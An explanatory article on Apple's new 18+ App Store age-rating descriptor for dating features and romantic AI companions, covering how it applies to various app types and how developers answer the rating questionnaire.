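# Apple's 18+ App Store rating for dating apps and romantic AI companions

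## What Apple announced and how App Store age ratings work

Every app in Apple's App Store shows a minimum age rating on its page, which in most countries is 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+. In early November 2026 Apple told developers that it will rate at least 18+ any app that helps real people find a date or a partner, and any app with a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Until then Apple's rating form had no question specifically about dating or companions.

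### The notice

Apple made the announcement in a few short paragraphs on its developer news page, directly below *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. It was out by late evening on Monday 2 November 2026, California time, when Agarwal (2026) reported it in *Apple is adding new App Store age ratings*.

The notice introduces two new "content descriptors", Apple's term for the kinds of content and features that a developer declares. Shared Location is for apps that let users share their real-world location with another person or a group. Dating and Relationships is for features that connect real people for dating or relationships, and also for "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". An app with Dating and Relationships gets a minimum rating of 18+. Apple's reference page for the whole scale, *Age ratings values and definitions*, lists Shared Location among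 the things that even a 4+ app may contain, though some countries are stricter.

Developers answer the new questions in App Store Connect, the website and app they use to submit and manage their apps. From 16 November 2026, when the questions go live, developers must answer them when they submit an update or change anything in the rating form. They must answer for every app by 12 January 2027, even if they have no update planned. Apple's notice doesn't mention a penalty for missing the January deadline. After its previous similar deadline, Apple refused updates from developers who had not answered, and it will probably do the same again.

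Among AI companions, Apple's change covers only those with romantic functions, as Rechsteiner (2026) describes it in *App Store*. A chatbot that plays a study partner, a mentor or a friend, and never turns sexual or romantic, is outside the descriptor and keeps whatever rating results from the developer's other answers to Apple's age-rating questions. A broader summary, that Apple is restricting AI companions to adults, soon circulated and appears in the web address of the report Rechsteiner links to, by the technology news site TechCrunch. "Restricting" is also too strong a word, because an age rating describes an app and does not check anybody's age.

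### Who declares, who calculates, who blocks

The developer fills in the age rating questionnaire in App Store Connect, answering yes or no to some items, such as gambling, and choosing how often the content occurs, "infrequent" or "frequent", for others. Apple then converts the answers into one global rating and separate ratings for countries with their own rules, according to Apple's *Set an app age rating*, and the store displays the result on the app's page. A developer can raise the calculated rating, but can lower it only with an official rating from a national regulator, in the few countries where Apple accepts one.

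The highest age rating an app in the App Store can have is 18+. Apple labels apps with graphic sexual content "Unrated" and does not publish unrated apps in the store, so a romantic companion app rated 18+ still cannot include such content.

Whether a rating stops a download depends on the user's account settings and local law. If a parent sets a content limit for a child, the App Store leaves apps above that limit out of its Today, Games and Apps tabs and its editorial stories (Apple, 2025). A parent who also uses Ask to Buy, which sends a child's download requests to the parent for approval, can allow a single app despite the limit and withdraw permission later. In Brazil, Australia and Singapore, Apple has blocked 18+ downloads since 24 February 2026 for any user it has not confirmed as an adult, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. Where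 the law requires no such check, the rating may not prevent any downloads on an account without content limits.

### AI companions and how many people download them

An AI companion is a chatbot presented as a character, such as a friend, mentor or partner, with whom the user has a continuing relationship. General-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT can fill the same role, and many people use them for emotional support, but companion apps are built and marketed for that role. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the five companion apps with the largest user bases: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Most of them let the user choose the character's looks, gender, age and background story. A Replika user creates a single companion, which appears as an animated figure in its own room and keeps a diary, while HiWaifu offers a marketplace of mostly anime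 characters to role-play with.

Some of these apps offer both romantic and non-romantic companions. Replika's store description offers a "romantic partner or mentor", and only the romantic partner falls under the new descriptor, although the rating will apply to the whole app. Rauh and colleagues found erotic content to be common across the five apps, in differing amounts. Paradot has a "dating space" with role-play prompts, and Linky mixes AI characters with what look like messages from human users, as a dating app might. The researchers tested the Android versions, and the iPhone versions may be tamer. Still, their findings suggest that the rule will cover most of the best-known dedicated companion apps, and that the exemption for non-romantic companions will matter mainly to tutors, coaches, wellness characters and the like.

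The leading companion apps had reached 220 million downloads worldwide by the summer of 2025 across the App Store and Google's Play Store. The figure comes from Сизов (2026), in *Apple обмежує доступ до ШІ додатків для знайомств*, a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's report. It is a running total, so today's number must be higher, though it is unclear by how much. Someone who tries three apps adds three downloads, and the total includes companion apps that aren't romantic. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of active companion apps that rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

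This audience includes minors. In a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which the same researchers cite, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. It is unclear how many used one romantically, because the survey's 33% figure for "social" uses combines romance with friendship, emotional support and conversation practice. However, one person interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) recalled starting a relationship with an AI partner as a minor, when nobody asked for proof of age.

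### How the scale came to have an 18+

For years the App Store rated apps 4+, 9+, 12+ or 17+. In July 2025, Apple kept 4+ and 9+, dropped 12+ and 17+, and added 13+, 16+ and 18+. According to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*, Apple moved all existing apps to the new ratings using answers their developers had already given. The public saw the new ratings that autumn, with iOS 26 and the matching software releases for Apple's other devices. Devices on older software still show the old ratings.

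Apple introduced a longer questionnaire along with the new tiers, adding compulsory questions about in-app controls (such as parental controls), an app's capabilities, medical and wellness topics, and violence. Developers had until 31 January 2026 to answer, and after that Apple accepted no updates from those who had not. Mendes reported in *Apple rolls out new App Store age ratings and developer requirements* that Apple's email to developers reminded them to count every feature of an app, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when judging how often sensitive content occurs. Since the summer of 2025, developers of companion apps have therefore had to count what their chatbots produce, but the questionnaire had no place to declare a chatbot as a companion.

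In 2026, Apple also added a question about social media. It asked developers whether their apps let users redistribute, amplify or interact with other people's content through a feed or something similar, and from September 2026 it required an answer with every new app or update. The immediate purpose was to support Time Allowances, a parental control in iOS 27 that lets parents limit the time a child spends in a category of apps. Apple needed to know which apps belonged under Social Media, whatever category their developers had picked. Social media features now also result in a 13+ rating on the general scale.

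The November questions are the third extension of the form in about sixteen months. Both 2026 additions cover what an app lets people do, whereas the old scale mostly covered what they might see, such as violence, swearing, nudity and drugs. This matters especially for dating apps, because an app with none of that content can still introduce a fourteen-year-old to strangers.

### What changes, and for whom

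The new rating will affect dating services with adult-only terms the least. Developers often set a minimum age in their end-user licence agreement, the contract a user accepts on installing the app. Apple already required developers to raise an app's rating to match this age if it was higher than the rating Apple had calculated. Apple added the option to do so in its July 2025 overhaul, according to the developer notice quoted in *Updated Age Ratings in App Store Connect* (2025). A service that admits only adults should therefore already have been showing an 18+ rating. Rechsteiner and Сизов both say that most large dating services admit only adults, but both are repeating the same TechCrunch observation.

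The new rule mainly affects dating apps that accept teenagers and those whose developers never raised the rating. Under the general scale, an app can have user chat and user-generated content and still be rated 4+. Apple's calculation could therefore give 4+ to a dating app with profiles, matching and messages if it had no suggestive content to declare, unless the developer's own terms required a higher rating. From now on, a dating feature alone will make an app 18+.

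The change is bigger for romantic companion apps. Before November, developers could declare romance only under the headings for suggestive or sexual content, and the rating depended on how much there was. Apple gives "mild romantic intimacy" as an example of sexual content, and an app could be rated 13+ if it occurred infrequently and 18+ if it occurred frequently. Under the new descriptor, frequency doesn't matter. An app with a companion that engages the user romantically is rated 18+ even if the developer can truthfully say that sexual content is rare, so an existing app may go from 13+ to 18+ without any change to its code.

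Makers of non-romantic companions can answer "no" and do nothing further, provided that the answer is true of what the chatbot does in practice. The answer is less clear for general-purpose chatbots. Сизов notes that the rule may affect apps in which companionship is one function among many, as well as dedicated companion apps, so developers of these chatbots have to decide whether a romantic character that a user can coax out of the assistant counts as a feature of the app. Developers of all other apps only have to answer two extra questions before 12 January.

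Parents do not have to do anything for the new ratings to take effect. A limit of 16+ or lower on a child's account will block more apps than before as developers answer Apple's age-rating questions and ratings rise. Adults may find the rule a nuisance in countries where Apple blocks 18+ downloads, because Apple must confirm that they are over 18 before they can download a companion app newly rated 18+.

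### Apple's reasons and the public response

Apple gave its reasons in half a sentence, saying the descriptors help ensure that ratings "accurately reflect" an app's features and "are in accordance with local regulations". It then discussed only one country, Brazil, where local rules require an adult rating for dating features. AppleInsider's *Apps with dating & location sharing features must be disclosed* (2026) also attributed the change to growing regulation around the world. Apple made no argument about harm, cited no research on teenagers and chatbots, and did not explain why a romantic companion should be in the same tier as gambling.

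On 30 July 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to question the reliability of App Store ratings. Ossoff (2026) argued that incorrect ratings can expose minors to predators and sexual material while giving parents a false sense of security. *Sen. Ossoff Launches Inquiry into App Store Age Ratings*, published by his office, cites an app whose rating fell from 17+ to 12+ without clear justification, which removed a block that families had relied on. Apple did not mention the inquiry in November. The new questions came three months after the letter, which at most suggests a link, and Brazil's rules would explain them without one.

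Public reaction to the announcement was slight. Technology sites covered it within a day, and Engadget's *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps* (Moon, 2026) treated it mainly as a story about dating. But no dating company, companion-app maker or child-safety group seems to have made a public statement about it. The dating companies' silence is easy to understand, since the big ones lose almost nothing. The child-safety groups' silence is a little more surprising, because at least one of them had asked for more than Apple delivered. In April 2025 the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions with experts from Stanford's medical school. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions, including those that act as friends or mentors rather than romantic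 partners.

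## Deciding whether an app has dating or romantic companion features

The developer of an ordinary dating app, or of an app sold as an AI girlfriend, obviously has to declare Dating and Relationships. Romance games are harder to classify, and so are general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, which may play a romantic partner if the user asks.

### The wording of the definition

Apple's descriptor joins dating or relationship features and romantic companions with "and/or", so an app needs only one of them to fit it. Apple's examples of dating or relationship features are profiles, matching or introductions "intended to connect people for these purposes". Its example of a romantic companion is a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" that has sexual or romantic exchanges with the user, "whether scripted or generated".

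Apple asks about features, so it shouldn't matter how small a part of the app they are, though Apple doesn't say so explicitly. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reads the rule the same way. Its article *Az Apple csak 18 éven felülieknek engedi letölteni az erotikus AI* says an app gets an 18+ rating even if romance is a marginal part of it. Google's test for its Play Store is narrower. According to *Dating App*, Google's help entry for developers, the answer is yes only if people "primarily" use the app to find dates or sexual relationships. The developer of an app with a minor dating feature could therefore truthfully answer no to Google and yes to Apple.

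An app can fall under the descriptor without any sexual content, because Apple wrote "sexual or romantic". A chatbot that calls itself the user's boyfriend and sends loving messages every morning is a romantic companion even if it never mentions sex, so filtering out only sexual content doesn't exempt the app.

Apple's examples use the word "intended" only for dating. Profiles and matching count if the developer means them to bring people together for dating or a relationship. For companions, Apple describes what the character does with the user without mentioning the developer's intent. This difference may be unintentional, but it is important for chatbots that were not designed as partners.

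Apple introduces its examples with "may include", so the list isn't complete, and a character that isn't persistent could in theory still be a virtual companion. But people don't usually call something a companion if it disappears after one conversation, and "persistent" is the best clue to what Apple means. Apple doesn't define "persistent", "companion" or "romantic", or say whether "relationship" includes friendship. The word almost certainly excludes friendship, since otherwise every app for meeting new friends would be rated 18+.

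### Five questions in order

The following order of questions is an interpretation of Apple's wording. Apple itself only asks for the final declaration.

1. Does the app introduce users to other real people, or help them find each other? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Is dating or finding a partner one of the purposes of that feature? If so, the descriptor applies and the remaining questions don't matter.
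3. Does the app have a character, avatar or chatbot personality that the user can come back to?
4. Does this character have romantic or sexual exchanges with the user? A love story between two other characters doesn't count.
5. Did the developer design those exchanges, knowingly permit them, or merely fail to make them impossible?

The descriptor applies if the developer designed the app for romantic interaction, and probably applies if the developer knows such interaction is happening and lets it continue. It probably doesn't apply if users can have romantic interactions with the app only by defeating its safeguards, although Apple's wording is unclear on this point.

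Applied to common kinds of app, the questions give these answers:

| App | Does the descriptor apply? | Clear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Dating app | Yes | Clear |
| Friend-finding app with no dating purpose | No | Clear |
| App for finding either friends or partners | Yes | Clear |
| Companion sold as a partner, including Replika | Yes | Clear |
| Character.AI, while it allows romantic characters | Yes | Clear |
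| Grok's animated companions, as launched in 2025 | Yes | Clear |
| Dating-simulation game with scripted romance | Probably | Disputed |
| Wellness chatbot that refuses romance | No | Clear, if the refusals hold |
| General-purpose chatbot that plays a partner on request | Depends on what the developer permits | Disputed |

### Apps that connect real people

An app where users swipe through profiles to find a date clearly has dating features. A matrimonial service, where relatives may do the searching, clearly qualifies too, because Apple names introductions and relationships as well as dating. An app that gives existing couples a shared calendar and a list of anniversaries is probably outside the definition because it doesn't introduce people to each other, even though it is about relationships in the everyday sense.

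Friend-finding apps often look like dating apps, with photos, profiles, matching and private messages, but they have a different purpose. Some users of any such app will flirt, and a few will end up together, but that alone doesn't mean the matching feature is "intended" for dating. It does count as intended for dating if the developer adds a "looking for a relationship" option to the profile or advertises the app to single people.

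Some apps, such as Tekero from Barcelona, have mixed purposes. Tekero's users post what they are looking for, such as a partner, a friend, a travel companion or people to play a board game with, and see others who want the same. Its developer, Gleb, described it on Apple's developer forum after App Review, which checks apps before publication, rejected it in August 2026. Gleb writes in *I built the app people told me they wanted* that Apple said the app "primarily includes dating features" and that the store already had enough of those. Testers had told Gleb that it was "not just dating".

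That rejection was about duplication. The guideline Apple applied, which Gleb says it rewrote in June to name dating explicitly, requires a new dating app to offer a "meaningfully different or improved experience". The age rating is a separate question and a much easier one for Tekero. Finding a partner is one of the app's purposes, so the descriptor applies whether or not the reviewers were right that dating is its main purpose.

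Together, the two rules give developers a reason to understate an app's dating features. Declaring Dating and Relationships brings an 18+ rating and draws attention to the app's place in a category where Apple turns away new apps. Calling it a friendship app would avoid both problems if Apple accepted the description. Gleb's case suggests that App Review gives more weight to what the features do than to how the developer describes them.

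### Apps sold as companions

Some companion apps have names that make the answer clear, such as Just Web It's *Romantic AI Girlfriend Chat*. In May 2026 it was rated 16+, and its developer had declared frequent suggestive themes and infrequent sexual content. The developer may have answered the old form honestly, but under the new one the app must be rated 18+.

Replika is less open about romance on its store page. Rauh and colleagues quoted a store description that offered a "romantic partner or mentor", but in June 2026 Replika's App Store text described the app as "the AI to do life with", which remembers the user's plans, suggests taking a walk and encourages the user to reconnect with friends. The text mentioned relationships only as something to talk about and did not suggest that the app could be a romantic companion.

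Bark, which sells child-monitoring tools, says in its *replika app review* for parents that users choose the companion's gender and relationship status. Protect Young Eyes, which also reviews apps for parents, found that Replika sold sexual features as in-app purchases. Rauh and colleagues found erotic content in the Android version. Together, these findings put Replika well inside the definition, because the user returns to the same character, the character can be a romantic partner, and the company sells that as an option.

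Replika, made by Luka, already had an 18+ rating before the new question existed, so its rating needn't change, but the explanation under it should. In April 2026 the app's page listed only infrequent profanity and wellness topics, both of which belong at 9+ on Apple's general scale. Luka therefore probably raised the rating itself to match an adults-only policy. If Luka now declares Dating and Relationships, parents will be able to see why the app is for adults, which the page didn't explain before.

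A single feature can determine whether a much larger app has to declare the descriptor. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated 3D companions to its chatbot, Grok, and, as Сизов notes, let users unlock sexual content with them. Each companion is a lasting avatar, and xAI designed the sexual exchanges. If the companions still work as they did at launch, Grok has to declare the descriptor because of them, regardless of what its ordinary assistant would say to a lovesick user. The 18+ rating would apply to the whole app, even for people who only use it to summarise documents.

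Users create most of the characters on Character.AI. Its store page, *Character AI*, advertised "millions of user-generated AI Characters" in May 2026, and Сизов lists lovers, boyfriends and girlfriends among the companions that people create on such apps. The company's own model writes every reply, so it does more than host these characters, and Apple's definition doesn't depend on who created them. User-generated content is a separate item on the form, and declaring it doesn't excuse a developer from declaring a romantic companion.

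Character.AI could answer no only if it kept romance out of all its characters, which would be a large moderation job on a platform of that size. In May it declared infrequent sexual content, and nothing it declared would on its own have required a rating above 13+, but its App Store page showed 18+. Protect Young Eyes' *Character.AI* review lists a lower rating, Teen, on Google's store.

### Whether an age limit inside the app helps

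Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, writes that Character.AI claimed its platform was safe for users aged 13 and up, although many of its chatbots plainly weren't suitable for them. In late 2025, the company stopped offering users under 18 open-ended chat with its characters, the feature that had made it popular. By May 2026, its App Store page also listed parental controls and age assurance, meaning methods of establishing a user's age.

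Under Apple's wording, a developer would still have to declare Dating and Relationships even if the app kept every minor from reaching a romantic character. Apple set the 18+ minimum for apps that "include" the feature, with no exception for apps that switch it off for minors.

Apple's exception for social media lets developers declare "Social Media Disabled for Users Under 13" if, at a minimum, the app checks the user's age range through Apple's Declared Age Range API before turning on social features. The API gives the app the user's age band without their birthday. Apple added Dating and Relationships to the same reference page without a matching option, so the omission was probably deliberate. In Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam, disabling social media for users under 13 doesn't change an app's rating.

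The store pages of Replika and Character.AI provide one piece of evidence on the other side. Both carry a standard note that some content "may be rated higher" than the app but that the developer manages access through in-app controls. So Apple does seem to allow an app to have a lower rating than some of the content locked inside it. If this applied to romance, a developer could keep a 13+ rating and lock the romantic companion behind an age check. But Apple doesn't explain in its rating instructions how that would work, and a standard note on a store page is a weak reason to ignore an explicit minimum of 18+. A developer who wants teenage customers would be safer removing romance for everybody or putting it in a separate app.

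The question may soon not matter for Character.AI, whose parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep operating under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Families of teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves have sued the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

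Character.ai told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and that it hoped to find a buyer who would continue it. If it doesn't find one, it will shut the platform down. dpa-AFX reported in *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) that the company plans to complete a sale by the end of the year. By Apple's January deadline, a new owner may be responsible for filling in the form, or the app may have shut down.

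### Games with scripted romance

In a dating-simulation game, the player courts one or more characters by choosing what to say and do, and the characters respond with prewritten lines, so no AI is needed. Apple's phrase "whether scripted or generated" seems to cover these games, since the love interest is a scripted character who stays throughout the game and speaks romantically to the player.

A developer could object that "scripted" refers to companion apps that run on prewritten replies, not to characters in games. A game character isn't a companion in the same way, because the relationship ends when the story does, and the player often controls a hero who has their own name and history. The character is then in love with the hero rather than the player, who is more like a reader.

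Another part of the form gives the objection some support. The separate descriptor for sexual content covers non-explicit depictions, and its examples include "erotic or sensual dialog." Under this descriptor, which clearly covers romance in a story, infrequent "mild romantic intimacy" leads to a 13+ rating. If every romantic character in a game also counted as a virtual companion, a game in which the player takes part in the romance would rarely be rated 13+ for "mild romantic intimacy."

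It seems reasonable to distinguish romance between characters, such as a kiss in a cutscene, from romantic exchanges with the player, such as a character saying "I love you" and waiting for a reply. Dating simulations are built around such exchanges, so their developers should probably declare the descriptor for dating or romantic companion features, particularly if players appear under their own names or can keep talking to the character after the story ends.

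A fantasy adventure is harder to classify if marrying the blacksmith is one of many things the player can do. Taken literally, Apple's example covers the blacksmith, and PCWPlus's reading, in which even marginal romance is enough, would make the whole game 18+. It is hard to believe that Apple wants this, since it accepts infrequent realistic violence at 13+. But Apple hasn't ruled it out, and a developer who answers no is relying on the ordinary meaning of "companion" and on the reviewer reading the word the same way.

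### Chatbots that refuse romance

The descriptor doesn't apply to a wellness chatbot that never engages in romance, even if the chatbot is a persistent companion that has a name and a warm manner, remembers the user's troubles and greets the user every morning. An app's store category doesn't determine whether the descriptor applies, since Replika is listed under Health & Fitness.

Apple's example narrows "romantic content" to romantic exchanges between the character and the user. A very broad reading of the phrase could otherwise include a user telling the chatbot about a divorce, asking for advice on a first date or complaining about a boyfriend. A chatbot that responds kindly to a declaration of love, but explains that it can't be anyone's partner, has still refused to take part in a romantic exchange.

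The developer has to establish whether the chatbot keeps refusing to act as a romantic partner. A chatbot that turns down a direct request to be someone's girlfriend may still take on the role over several weeks of affectionate conversation, so a test with a single question proves little. An isolated slip that the developer corrects probably doesn't make the app a romantic companion. If testers can repeatedly get the chatbot to act as a romantic partner through ordinary conversation, the developer can no longer truthfully say that the app doesn't do it, whatever instructions the developer gave the model.

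OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens is an example of a firmer refusal. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the product, launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, restricts romantic and sexual chats. It also keeps the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the approach as no romantic language and no implied feelings. The restriction on feelings may be the more useful of the two for a companion app, because a character that says it misses the user is already close to acting as a romantic partner.

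### General-purpose chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most important disputed case. Their makers don't sell them as partners, but a user can ask one to act as a loving husband, and it may agree, depending on the product and its rules. Apple doesn't mention these chatbots in its announcement or definition.

The argument for including assistants is that many now remember earlier conversations and let the user set a lasting name and personality, so the same character persists from one conversation to the next. That fits Apple's description of a "conversational companion" with "generated" exchanges. Apple's definition doesn't specify who must propose the romance, and its examples of companions, unlike those of dating features, don't depend on what the developer intended. Apple's July 2025 reminder to count chatbot functions, quoted by 9to5Mac, also supports including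 assistants. And if the rule is meant to keep minors away from artificial partners, it makes little sense to exempt the most widely installed chatbots.

App Review has objected to what a chatbot might produce as well as to what its developer built it to do. In 2023 it refused an update to BlueMail, an email app that had begun to use ChatGPT to draft messages. According to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023), the reviewers were concerned that the tool could generate content unsuitable for children, and they asked the developer to raise the rating from 4+ to 17+ or add content filtering. Apple's willingness to accept a filter suggests that it cared about what the developer allowed and didn't require the developer to make romance or any other content impossible.

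The argument against starts from the word "companion". Apple could have written "chatbot" or "AI assistant", as it did in its 2025 email, but chose a narrower term. Its phrase "that engages a user" also fits a character with a romantic role better than an assistant that goes along with a request. Almost any language model will write a love letter if prompted cleverly enough. If that were sufficient, email apps, translation apps and homework helpers with a chat window would all count as romantic companions, and parents would no longer learn anything from the descriptor.

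ChatGPT for Teens makes the broad reading seem even stranger. OpenAI places people in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers and adults therefore use the same app with different rules. If romantic role-play by adults made ChatGPT a romantic companion, the whole app would be rated 18+, and a parental limit of 16+ would block even the romance-free version OpenAI designed for teenagers. Apple may accept that result, since it made no exception for age limits inside an app. But it would be odd for Apple to do this to the most widely known chatbot without mentioning it in the announcement.

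Apple's age limit for its own assistant is weaker evidence in the same direction. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI, the new conversational version of Siri, to users under 13, so it evidently thinks a general assistant can be suitable for teenagers, but that is little evidence that it thinks the same of an assistant willing to play Tom.

The narrow reading works better for an assistant that can write a romantic scene in a story, or that plays a lover only after the user tricks it. It is much less convincing when the developer's rules allow romantic role-play and the app saves the character for later sessions. The user then has a persistent romantic companion that the developer knowingly permits. The app's other uses don't change this, just as Grok's ability to summarize documents doesn't change the status of its companions. A gallery of ready-made girlfriends or a "partner" setting in the menu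 would remove the remaining doubt.

Developers who want to answer no can forbid lasting romantic roles for all users, including adults, and test the ban with long conversations that begin innocently. Developers who allow adults to have a character in a lasting romantic role should expect to declare it. After the January deadline, the ratings on their store pages will show how they interpreted the question.

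## Answering the questionnaire and working out the rating

After deciding whether an app includes dating or a romantic companion, the developer has to declare this in App Store Connect and complete the rest of the age rating form.

### Filling in the form

Only the Account Holder and people with the Admin, App Manager or Marketing role in the developer's account can answer the questions. In a larger company, the person filling in the form may not be the one who knows how the chatbot behaves in long conversations. According to Apple, the procedure is as follows:

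1. Open the app in App Store Connect, choose App Information and click Set Up Age Ratings, or Edit if the app already has a rating.
2. Select the in-app controls and capabilities that the app has. The controls are parental controls and age assurance. The capabilities include user-generated content, messaging, advertising, social media and now Shared Location.
3. Answer the questions about content, which cover mature themes, medical and wellness topics, sexuality and nudity, violence, and games of chance and contests. Apple lists Dating and Relationships under mature themes, next to swearing, horror and drugs.
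4. Look at the calculated rating and raise it if necessary.
5. Add a link to a web page about the app's suitability for different ages, if there is one.
6. Save the answers, then check the ratings for individual countries and for devices with older software.

Apple's tables list Dating and Relationships without a frequency, so it works like gambling, which has a true-or-false value in the sample answers in *Read the age-rating declaration*. A developer can't answer "infrequent" for a companion that is only occasionally romantic.

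A developer who answers yes must still answer the questions about sexual content. For a romantic companion, this includes declaring how often erotic dialogue occurs and whether any of it is explicit. Explicit text alone can keep an app out of the store, because Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) define banned sexual material as "explicit descriptions or displays" meant to arouse.

Apple gives examples of each kind of content but no number that separates infrequent from frequent. A game's developer can count its love scenes, but a chatbot's developer has to estimate how often it will produce erotic dialogue, because that depends largely on what users ask for. Under the old questions, an app's rating could depend on that estimate, but it no longer does if the developer declares the app a romantic companion.

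The form shows the calculated rating near the end. If it is 4+ or 9+, the developer can also place the app in the store's Kids category, a choice that becomes permanent once App Review approves the app. If the developer overrides the calculated rating with a higher one, the override applies in every country, though Apple may convert it where a country has its own scale. The content descriptors on the store page still depend on the answers, so a companion company that has already raised its rating to 18+ must still answer the new question.

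Developers who distribute an app in the European Union through another marketplace or their own website can also choose Unrated. A sexually explicit AI companion could reach iPhones in the EU this way, although Apple wouldn't publish it in the App Store. The link to a page about age suitability is optional, and Apple doesn't suggest in its instructions that the link affects the rating. An AI companion company could use the page to explain who may use which characters.

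Developers with many apps can use software instead of the form to submit their answers and retrieve the rating for each territory, according to Apple's *Age Ratings*. Scripts written for an earlier questionnaire will need new fields. When Apple added the social media question, the app developer Blake Crosley warned in *The App Store's Social Media Checkbox and What It Costs* (2026) that a hand-written script would keep working only until Apple required the new answer.

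### When the answers are due

Developers have had to answer the new questions with every update since 16 November 2026, and the deadline for all other apps is 12 January 2027. Apple hasn't said what happens to an app whose developer misses the deadline.

In early December, Apple's *Upcoming Requirements*, a list of deadlines for developers, had no entry for the January date. The omission may not mean much, because the list also didn't include the social media question, which Apple had made compulsory in September.

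The previous round, when Apple refused updates from developers who missed the deadline, is a better guide. Before that deadline, a developer asked in the forum thread *Apple’s age rating deadline* whether the block would be permanent or whether answering late would lift it. 9to5Mac reported that it would last until the developer answered the questions. If Apple does the same again, late developers will be able to fix the problem in a few minutes, and apps that never get updates won't be affected.

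An abandoned companion app could wrongly stay at 13+ after January unless Apple intervenes. Apple can't recalculate its rating from existing answers, as it did when it introduced the current scale, because no earlier question covered romantic companions.

Apple has enforced at least one other declaration more strictly. In October 2024 it began refusing updates in the EU from developers who hadn't declared their trader status, and in February 2025 it began removing their apps from the store there. It did this to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, and it hasn't announced anything similar for the age rating questions.

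Developers who leave the form until the last week may also find that they can't edit it. In the 2025 round, some posters in another forum thread, *New age ratings update*, couldn't edit the new fields. One reply said the fields opened only when a version of the app was in the "Prepare for submission" state. Apple's current instructions don't mention this condition. If it still applies, a developer with no update planned would have to start one just to answer the questionnaire.

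### How the answers become a rating

Apple's tables assign each answer a minimum tier, and the app's rating is the strictest of these. An app with ten answers at 13+ is still rated 13+, and a single 18+ answer makes the rating 18+ regardless of the others.

Apple doesn't publish the formula, but its tables make sense only if read this way. PPC Land's *Apple forces 13 rating on apps with social feeds from September* (2026) describes a similar calculation, in which social media sets a minimum of 13+ and other answers can raise the rating.

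Apple makes a separate calculation for each country with its own rules. Australia differs from the general scale only for loot boxes and infrequent simulated gambling, so dating and romance get the ordinary 18+ there. Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam have complete scales of their own. Brazil's runs from AL, for all ages, to A18, South Korea's from All to 19+, and Vietnam's from 00+ to 18+. These are the values most relevant to dating, location and companion apps in Apple's tables as of early December 2026:

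| Answer | General scale | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating and Relationships | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |
| Shared Location | 4+ | A16 | All | 00+ |
| Messaging and chat between users | 4+ | A12 | All | 00+ |
| User-generated content | 4+ | A6 | All | 00+ |
| Social media | 13+ | A16 | 15+ | 16+ |
| Health or wellness topics | 9+ | A10 | All | 12+ |
| Infrequent suggestive themes | 9+ | A12 | 12+ | 12+ |
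| Frequent suggestive themes | 16+ | A18 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Infrequent sexual content | 13+ | A12 | 12+ | 12+ |
| Frequent sexual content | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |

Dating and Relationships is in the top tier on all four scales, but how much it raises an app's rating depends on the country. Romantic AI Girlfriend Chat, which had a 16+ rating in May 2026, had declared frequent suggestive themes and infrequent sexual content. Under the current tables, those two answers give A18 in Brazil, 12+ in South Korea and 16+ in Vietnam. Adding Dating and Relationships therefore leaves the app at A18 in Brazil but raises it from 12+ to 19+ in South Korea.

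Apple's documents are inconsistent about which apps get a Korean rating. Its tables give one to every app available in South Korea, but a notice from the summer of 2026 mentions only apps in the Games and Entertainment categories. If only those apps get one, a dating app in another category would show 18+ in South Korea instead of 19+, and a family location app would show 4+ instead of All.

The regional tables also change fairly often, so an app's rating can change even if its developer doesn't submit new answers. In June 2026 Apple introduced Vietnam's scale and replaced Australia's 15+ tier with 16+. In October it moved infrequent suggestive themes from All to 12+ in South Korea.

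There are small errors as well. Brazil's table lists infrequent guns or other weapons at both A10 and A16. Crosley, who found a different inconsistency in July, advised developers to select the answer in the live form and trust the rating it shows over Apple's written explanations.

### Three worked examples

The first example in the table below is a companion app whose only relevant content is infrequent erotic dialogue. The second lets family members see one another on a map. The third is a dating app with private messages and location sharing.

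| App | General scale | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app, before the new descriptor | 13+ | A12 | 12+ | 12+ |
| The same companion app, after declaring Dating and Relationships | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |
| Family location-sharing app | 4+ | A16 | All | 00+ |
| Dating app with chat and location sharing | 18+ | A18 | 19+ | 18+ |

The companion app's old rating came from the row for infrequent sexual content, which includes erotic dialogue. Wellness advice from the character would not have changed the rating on any of the four scales, since that answer never has a stricter tier than the sexual content row. The new declaration raises the rating by five years on the general scale and by six or seven years on the three country-specific scales.

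The family app, which is designed to show parents where their eight-year-old is, gets the lowest possible rating on every scale except Brazil's, where Shared Location puts it at A16. Adding messages between parents and children wouldn't change this, because messaging is rated A12 in Brazil.

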